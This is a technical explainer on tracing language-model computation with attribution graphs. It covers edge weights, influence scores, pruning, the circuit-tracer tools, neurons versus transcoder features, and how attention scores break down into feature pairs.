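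### What an edge measures

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are of four kinds:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt;
- a feature node for each active feature at each position;
- an error node for the constant added at each layer and position;
- an output node for each likely next word.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Nothing in the graph accounts for them, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

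The edge weights follow from how a feature becomes active. Take a target feature with encoder vector e. Its pre-activation, the number that goes into JumpReLU, is h = e · x, where x is the residual stream at the target's layer and position. The stream is a sum of vectors that earlier parts of the network have added. Vectors added at the same position stay there unchanged, and attention heads bring in others from earlier positions. Since the attention weights are now constants, a head only multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix, namely its attention weight times its OV matrix. Each source therefore makes its own separate contribution to h. For a source feature with activation a and decoder vector d(ℓ) for layer ℓ, the contribution is

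edge(s→t) = a · Σ e · J(ℓ) d(ℓ)

where the sum runs over layers from the source's own up to the last one before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ) adds up all the routes from the source's position in layer ℓ to the target that use only residual connections and attention heads. Routes through another feature don't count, because that feature has edges of its own. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector takes the place of a · d(ℓ). For an output node, the word's output vector u takes the place of e.

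In an invented five-layer model, a "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas" has activation 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0) in layer 3 and (0, 1) in layer 4. One attention head in layer 5 carries both vectors to the last word of the prompt, with an attention weight of 0.5 and an OV matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. The output vector for "Austin" is (0.4, 0.2). Per unit of activation, the layer 3 vector contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the layer 4 vector contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the edge from "Texas" to "Austin" is 2 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. Anything the feature writes in layer 5 comes after the last attention layer, so it can't reach the last word.

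The edges into a feature add up to h, its value before JumpReLU, apart from any fixed bias terms. JumpReLU doesn't change this value if the feature is active, so an active feature's incoming edges add up to its activation. If "Texas" has an activation of 2, for example, 1.6 might come from the word "Dallas" and 0.4 from an error node.

A single backward pass from the target, with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalisation scales, gives the sensitivity of h to a write at any earlier layer and position. Dot products with the decoder vectors then give all the target's incoming edges at once, so software doesn't need to follow the routes one by one. The computation needed for a full graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, contrast this method with earlier work on feature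 circuits, in which researchers either zeroed each feature in turn or used rougher gradient estimates.

The edge weights are exact contributions in the local replacement model, but removing a contribution can have a larger effect than its size suggests. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 1 and a threshold of 0.7. Removing an edge of 0.4 lowers the pre-activation to 0.6, which switches the feature off, so its activation falls from 1 to 0. By default, the graph also has no nodes for features that are inactive on the prompt, even if the model gave its answer because something suppressed them.

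Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three paths lead to the answer, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, then through "say DAG" features. Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but they all feed the same later features, since only the word's first letter matters here. "National" has almost no influence on the output in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because the attention weights are held fixed.

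### Influence and the two scores

Most nodes affect the output through other nodes, so a single edge is a poor measure of a node's overall importance. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. To calculate it, the software takes the absolute value of each edge weight and divides it by the sum of the absolute values for all edges into the same target, so that each target's inputs add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

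The strength of a path is the product of its entries in A. Multiplying A by itself gives a matrix A² whose entries are the total strengths of all two-step paths, A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum of them all:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. An attribution graph has no loops, so every power of A beyond the length of the longest path is zero and the sum is finite. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I, which gives the formula on the right. If the graph has several output nodes, a node's influence on the output is the average of its influence on each, weighted by the probabilities of the output words.

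For the "Texas" feature above, the inputs of 1.6 and 0.4 become 0.8 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from error. Suppose that "Austin" is the only output and receives 0.6 from "Texas", 0.3 directly from "Dallas" and 0.1 from the same error node. Then

- the influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78;
- the influence of the error node is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22.

The influence of "Texas" is 0.6, but this overlaps with the other two influences because "Texas" only passes on what it receives. Everything that reaches the output starts at either an embedding node or an error node, so the influences of those two kinds of node always add up to 1.

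The replacement score is the share that starts at embedding nodes, 0.78 in this example. The completeness score measures single steps instead of whole paths. It is the fraction of nodes' inputs that come from features or embeddings, with each receiving node weighted by its influence on the output. The output, "Austin", has weight 1 and gets 0.9 of its input from such nodes. "Texas" has weight 0.6 and gets 0.8, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.86. An error early in a long path lowers the replacement score by the path's full strength, but the completeness score still counts the later steps that start at features.

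The two scores can differ widely. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the largest CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. About 39% of the influence on the answer therefore began in error nodes. On some prompts, error nodes hide almost the whole computation. Draye and colleagues report higher scores, about 0.95 and 0.8, for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

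Influence scores don't show whether a node's effect was positive or negative. Suppose a feature receives +4 from "Dallas" and −3 from an error node, which leaves an activation of 1. With absolute values, "Dallas" gets a share of 4/7 and the error node 3/7. Ameisen and colleagues also allow setting negative edges to zero, which gives "Dallas" the whole share and the error node none. With either method, a reader has to check the signed edges to see whether a node with high influence raised or lowered the probability of the answer. Ranking nodes by influence still has some support, since influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

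Matching the model's output more closely doesn't guarantee a better graph. In their part of *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to make the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the predictions improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a high replacement score and got unstable, noisy results. Most developers therefore still train to minimize reconstruction error and use the scores only to evaluate the result.

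The scores also depend on calculating the error correctly. Some transcoders have a skip connection, a linear map from input to output alongside the features. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, a widely used tracing library left out this map when it computed the error, which made the error nodes and their outgoing edges too large. The bug, fixed in January 2026, would have affected graphs of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 that used such transcoders.

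### Pruning

With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning cuts the graph down in two passes:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest until together they hold 80% of the total influence.
2. Recalculate influence on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its entry in A times the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they hold 98% of the total score.

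These are Anthropic's default thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Pruning with them typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For long prompts, the software can save time by computing edges only for the most influential nodes found so far, treating the rest as errors until it reaches them.

To measure what pruning loses, the researchers count every removed node as an error node. If pruning removed "Texas" from the example, its 0.6 would count as error, and only the direct connection from "Dallas" would remain. The replacement score would drop from 0.78 to 0.3.

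Ameisen and colleagues give results at four node thresholds for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning this graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers its completeness by 0.17. Pruning it further to 27 lowers completeness by another 0.12, over four times as much per node removed. The default makes the graph small enough to read in one sitting but leaves 30% of the weighted input to the remaining nodes unexplained. Many pruned graphs are much larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

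Training a sparser transcoder is another way to get a smaller graph. Shabalin and colleagues found that combining sparser transcoders with pruning worked best on GPT-2. They recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to size.

### Graphs whose nodes are whole token states

Ferrando and Voita trace information flow routes through a graph whose nodes are whole token states. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) builds on this graph, using a separate edge for each head and each pair of positions. For any 100-token prompt and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the resulting graph has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. In an attribution graph, however, the set of nodes depends on the prompt's content. On the 18-layer model, 100 tokens would give about 8,800 feature nodes,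 and a different passage would activate different features.

Token-state graphs need no transcoders and have no error nodes, because their edges are the model's own operations. Researchers can therefore run the model with only a subgraph's edges switched on. Kervadec and colleagues did this on Wikipedia text with ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked edges by the size of the vector each one carries and traced backwards from the last token's final state. About 0.1% of the edges recovered the model's most likely next word. With 1%, the subgraph recovered the words that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability.

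However, the nodes of the token-state graph still mix concepts such as "Texas" and "capital". An attribution graph separates these concepts but does not show what each head contributed, because one edge weight sums over every head and route that connects two features. To find out which head carried "Texas" to the last word, a researcher has to break the edge weight down by head or use the token-state graph.

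### The open tools

Hanna and colleagues wrote circuit-tracer, the open library that Anthropic announced in May 2025. It computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and runs interventions on the features. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and one prompt, but no contrasting prompt or metric. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next words, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. Since February 2026, it has also been able to trace back from the difference between two words, such as "Austin" and "Sacramento", which reintroduces the kind of comparison used in patching.

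Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They found "Texas" features in the graph, multiplied their activations by −4, and raised the "California" features to ten times their original values. The top answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. So the same basic mechanism appears in a small open model from another company, though the intervention had to be strong.

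A CLT can be much larger than the model it describes. The library keeps decoder weights on disk and loads only those it needs, so Gemma-2-2B fits on a free cloud GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. Since January 2026, the library has supported almost any open model, as long as someone has trained transcoders for it and mapped where its layers are. The coverage below is current as of April 2026 and comes from the list on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page and the release notes from Decode Research, which now maintains the library.

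| Model family | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer, some cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta) | 8 billion | per-layer |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20 billion | cross-layer |

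Neuronpedia, a website run by the same organisation, lets people generate graphs without writing code. It supplies feature labels written by a language model, and users can share their graphs or upload graphs made with other software. It first supported Gemma-2-2B, later added a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, and has covered Gemma 3 since January 2026 (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). Users had made over 7,000 graphs there by August 2025.

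Circuit-tracer can't trace a newer model until someone trains transcoders for it. In November 2026, Neuronpedia also hosted Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, but the feature sets it listed by name for those models were sparse autoencoders, which circuit-tracer can't use in place of transcoders.

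## Learned features or the model's own neurons as nodes

Circuit-tracer needs transcoders because it builds its graphs from learned features. The model's own neurons need no extra training, so software can trace them on the day a company releases an open model. A graph that includes every neuron also has no error nodes, because nothing in it approximates the model. Researchers have trained transcoders because they have long believed that single neurons are too hard to understand. Several studies in 2026 challenged that belief.

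### Whether single neurons can be understood

The case for features starts from three observations: individual neurons respond to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and a model seems to spread each fact over many neurons. If all three hold, labelling neurons one by one would explain little, and researchers would need to learn a new set of units.

In 2023, the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated inputs looked strong. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026)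 but argues that better tools and newer models lead to a very different conclusion. The positive and negative signs of a neuron's activation, called its "poles", can mean different things, because a neuron with output vector w adds 3w to the residual stream when its activation is 3 and −3w when its activation is −3. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs.

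The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly a neuron's job is defined. For example, a "Titanic" neuron is also weakly active on steam engines and on voyages in general. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) is less favourable to neurons because it found that even those most strongly tied to one concept also responded to others. However, each concept tended to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap.

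Superposition is the usual explanation for mixed neurons, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are others. Two neurons could represent one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the model has no more concepts than neurons. Cammarata favours another explanation, in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then expands to neighbouring ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

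Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with an improved architecture but the same size and data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that the neurons of AlexNet, another early image model, explained its activations less well than principal components did. Both findings could be right if newer architectures produce neurons that are easier to interpret, but neither is much evidence about language models.

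Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. On this view, a learned dictionary might help with the residual stream but not with the MLP layers.

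*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. It interprets a neuron's output vector w with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, one slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ, records how the final layer's stream changes, and averages the response over many positions and prompts to get a matrix J(ℓ). A word with output vector u then gets the score u · J(ℓ)w, and the highest-scoring words are those the neuron tends to promote.

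One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

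A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. But an attribution graph covers only one occasion, so its nodes only need to make a clear contribution on that occasion. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has one meaning, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron fails a test that requires coherent inputs, but it seems to pass one that requires only a single role in the computation.

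Shone and Dunlap also tested whether representations change between layers, by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This makes neurons in different layers easier to compare, but it doesn't shorten a graph. Models repeatedly amplify information as the residual stream grows, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that a graph of neurons shows each repetition separately.

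Facts seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still make sense of them, but including them all gives the graph more nodes.

### How features compare with neurons

Even if neurons are readable, features might give simpler graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs, per-layer transcoders and neurons on their 18-layer research model. They set neurons below an activation threshold to zero, trying a range of thresholds. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction and on two interpretability scores assigned by a language model, and both did much better than the thresholded neurons.

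They also compared the graphs by average path length, the number of steps from the prompt to the output, weighted by each path's influence. In the earlier invented example, "Dallas" had an influence of 0.3 on "Austin" directly and 0.48 through "Texas", so the average path length is (0.3 × 1 + 0.48 × 2) / 0.78, or about 1.6. On the real prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. The per-layer graph included a seven-step path made entirely of "Copenhagen" features. If the transcoders had missed one of them, a reader could not have followed the path back to the prompt.

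Errors also accumulate over longer paths. On the "Examiner interviews" prompt, per-layer transcoders nearly matched the CLT's completeness score (0.78 against 0.80) but had a much lower replacement score (0.37 against 0.61). If 80% of the input at each step comes from interpretable nodes, 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of error, compared with only 41% along a four-step path.

Some of the CLT's advantage comes from its extra decoder weights. When trained with equal compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, including how well they reproduced the model's response to perturbations. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. Adding a skip connection to each per-layer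 transcoder, an alternative that takes less compute, reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 but did not improve the replacement score. The connection may have carried errors forward from earlier layers.

These results are good evidence for using CLTs over per-layer transcoders, at least for producing readable graphs. The evidence against using neurons is weaker, because zeroing every weak neuron also removes any that matter.

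### Splitting, absorption and lost geometry

Learned features have problems besides the compute needed to train them and the error nodes. One is splitting, where training divides a concept into features narrower than a reader wants. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has no single "say during" feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that features became less general as the CLT grew, so a smaller CLT might help, but it would also capture less of the computation. Splitting makes it harder to compare prompts, because the same mechanism may appear as different features in each one.

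A related problem is absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a more general one that should also be active. A dictionary might have a feature for US cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. A graph for a prompt about New York would then lack the "US city" node, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using that information. To address this, researchers have proposed Matryoshka dictionaries, which have several levels of generality.

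Features can also break up geometric structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving the hand from 0 by 6 positions and then 9 more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15. Attribution graphs for addition instead show "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards preserving information but not geometry.

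The lookup features may not be just an artefact, however. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from its inputs, so for a feature that reads two digits x and y, it has the form h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature that is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. Some intermediate step has to combine them first, and Ameisen and colleagues identify the lookup features as that step. They also found important features that don't fit the helix, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons, had already described addition as a collection of similar rules of thumb. Using neurons would avoid distortions from training a dictionary, but a list of neurons doesn't reveal a helix either.

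### Small circuits made of neurons

The strongest evidence for neurons as nodes comes from Arora and colleagues, who tested whether a small set of them can account for a behaviour. They used a standard benchmark for subject–verb agreement with four sentence templates. In the simplest, "The parents" should continue with "are", and the contrasting prompt, "The parent", with "is". Harder templates put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it:

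1. Score every unit by its attribution to the difference in logits between the right and wrong verb forms.
2. Keep the units with the highest scores.
3. Set all other units to their average values and measure how much of the difference remains (faithfulness).
4. Ablate the chosen units instead and measure how much remains (circuit completeness).

Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the nonlinearity acts on each of these activations separately, so each can have its own role. The output projection then spreads a neuron's contribution over the entries of the residual stream, so a single active neuron can produce thousands of non-zero entries.

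With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features from sparse autoencoders did. Scoring the neurons with RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Tests on two sizes of Gemma 2 also supported the conclusion. But a circuit with few neurons can still have a complicated diagram. When the researchers also selected edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 to get above 80% faithfulness.

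Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat-tuned version of Llama. Their method found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match those in the feature graph, including one for "state". Some descriptions fitted only loosely. For example, one "Dallas" neuron was described as mainly about Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron was described as detecting words ending in "un". Steering the groups nonetheless changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state".

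A test on 50 questions about state capitals is more convincing than the earlier experiment, in which the researchers chose the neurons and steering strengths by hand. They took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution and scaled its activation between zero and twice its original value. For most of the questions, scaling this one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore control an important step in retrieving a fact, even though changing the fact itself usually takes many neurons.

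### Why the comparisons disagree

Arora and colleagues found that neurons did as well as learned features, while Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse, but the two teams measured different things. Arora and colleagues measured how few units could account for a choice between two verb forms. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well features or thresholded neurons reproduced the model on general text, how easy they were to interpret, and how short and complete the resulting graphs were.

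They also selected neurons differently. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 but adds only 0.01 to the answer's logit per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 0.5 and adds 1 per unit. The first contributes 0.05 and the second 0.5. An activation threshold of 1 keeps the first neuron and drops the second, even though the second contributes ten times as much. Selecting by attribution does the opposite. The results also depend on where researchers measure, as the hundredfold difference between MLP outputs and activations shows, and on the attribution method, since RelP improved on integrated gradients.

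Neither study settles whether neurons or CLT features make better graphs. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not CLTs, and Ameisen and colleagues did not report graphs that kept all the neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may also have made neurons sparser, so the answer could depend on the model.

### How much of a model its strongest neurons explain

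Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the case for neurons beyond single tasks in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

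They then traced which neurons activate a given neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For instance, a neuron for "Colorado" also had a rare "tornado" mode. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison passages were random text, so recognising the topic may have been enough. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best.

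inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity result came from one model and left out its shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Once the shared expert counts too, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed for the same loss down to 12%.

The critics also tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Within each family of dense models, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number per token rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

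These figures are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because those circuits only have to account for one choice, and preserving nearly everything a model can predict takes far more neurons. But the figures weaken the idea that the whole computation on a token is small enough to read. The few hundred features per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest CLT are far easier to read, but they leave part of the computation in error nodes.

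Another objection concerns the text used to test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, because interpretability would be most useful in unfamiliar situations. Features can also work poorly on such text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Using neurons as nodes would avoid these error nodes, but descriptions of neurons based on ordinary text might not apply to unfamiliar text.

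Neurons have done reasonably well in practical tests so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text and to steer open models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered the models about as well as trained methods did. For circuit tracing, the main obstacle is now the size of the graphs. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they developed ADAG to group and describe them automatically.

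## Tracing why attention moves information

An attribution graph can represent the MLP layers with either features or neurons. In both cases, it fixes the attention weights at their values on the prompt, so it doesn't explain why each head attended where it did. On some prompts the answer depends mainly on where the heads attended, and even a correct graph then explains very little. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) still lists this as a limitation of graphs built with cross-layer transcoders.

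### What a graph with frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues computed a graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which ends in a second "Aunt". The graph shows only that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, and it could look much the same if the model had picked the most recent name. Researchers already knew how two-layer models complete such repetitions, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might be a kind of step backward.

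The missing step is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answered "B". The graph linked this answer to the letter B and to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seemed to be active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers could only conjecture how they led the model to "B".

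### Attention scores as sums over pairs

A head's score for attending from position i to position j is xᵢᵀ W xⱼ, where W stands for W_Qᵀ W_K. Suppose the stream at the query position i is a sum of feature vectors vₘ with activations aₘ, and the stream at the key position j is a sum of vectors vₙ with activations bₙ. Multiplying out gives

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ · bₙ · (vₘᵀ W vₙ)

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. The division is exact, as it is for the edges of a frozen graph.

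In an invented version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the second "Aunt" is the query and "Sally" is the key. Each has two active features, with the activations in brackets.

| Query feature | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | Key: "first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "a name comes next" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The match between "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle" contributes 3 of the total score of 5. If the text also mentions Tom, whose only active feature is "first name", again at 2, Tom's score is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2. If the head chooses only between these two names, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²), or 95%. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, both names would score 2 and get 50% each. The "first name" terms add 2 to both scores, so they don't affect the choice. Explaining where a head attends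 therefore requires comparing scores across positions as well as breaking down a single score.

The number of terms grows with the square of the number of features. With 235 active features at each position, one score has 55,225 feature pairs, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about 5.2 million scores for a prompt of 100 tokens, which makes roughly 286 billion pairs. Software can list the largest terms of any one score, but the heads and positions worth examining must be identified first.

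### QK attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, solved this selection problem by recording which heads carried each edge. They called the resulting explanations of attention QK attributions, and produced them for Claude 3.5 Haiku in three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, and compute edges only between features in adjacent layers.
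2. For each edge that crosses positions, calculate every head's contribution, its head loading.
3. For the heads with the highest loadings, divide the attention score into feature pairs and rank the terms by size.

If the source feature has activation a and vector v, and the target feature has activation a′ and vector v′, a head's loading is

loading = a · a′ · A · (v′ᵀ W_O W_V v)

where A is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's.

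The restriction to adjacent layers makes the second step feasible. An edge in a transcoder graph can span many layers and combine all the routes between them. At each layer, information can pass through any head or skip them all, so with 32 heads per layer there are 33⁵, or about 39 million, routes across five layers, not counting the token positions along the way.

This design has drawbacks. A concept that persists through many layers needs a node in each one. Edges that pass through an MLP layer are again gradient estimates, because no transcoder replaces the layer's nonlinearity, and they may hold only very close to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because the alternatives had larger errors. When they used sparse units to approximate attention layer outputs, errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions.

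In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method explains why attention heads moved "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their queries matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from the name to the title before it. They attended there because "first name" features on the query side matched "title preceding name" features on the key side.

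To test this, the researchers took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The intervention didn't change the information available for copying, so this is good evidence that the features determined where the heads attended. The researchers suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

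In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when features at the end of the prompt indicated that a multiple-choice answer was expected. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and activating them on A or C changed the model's answer. These results explain how the model selected the option it had marked as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. The graph suggests that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combined to activate the "correct answer" features, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

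In another case, most of the computation was in the choice of head. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that led to the answer received input from similar features on "banana", which didn't explain why the answers differed. The difference came from which heads attended to "banana", which a graph with frozen attention would not show. One set of heads attended to it when the colour matched and another when it didn't, and the two sets wrote different outputs to the residual stream. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 without first computing the answer.

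Pairs of query and key features can also lower an attention score. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a study of 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. Adding a statement of harmful intent to each question reduced accuracy to 48.1%. "Harm detection" features on the key side interacted with "refusal" features on the query side to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, which supports this explanation across the set of questions.

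Kamath and colleagues still have no automatic way to find the suppressing terms that matter, so a reader has to look through the scores at other positions to see why a head did not attend to them. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects the scores without appearing in any feature. If a text mentions two aunts, the model should presumably prefer the more recent one, but the researchers left that question open.

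The labels for heads apply only to the prompt under study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) found that the answer-selection mechanism also operates on a much wider range of text than multiple-choice questions. More generally, a head's behavior across ordinary text rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested.

### Attention units as nodes

A model can spread one function over several attention heads, so heads, like neurons, may be poor units of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model by training sparse units that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each unit to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. The restricted units also looked harder to interpret. The same team tried to train a wide layer of simple heads to imitate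 an original attention layer, but could not overcome the training difficulties.

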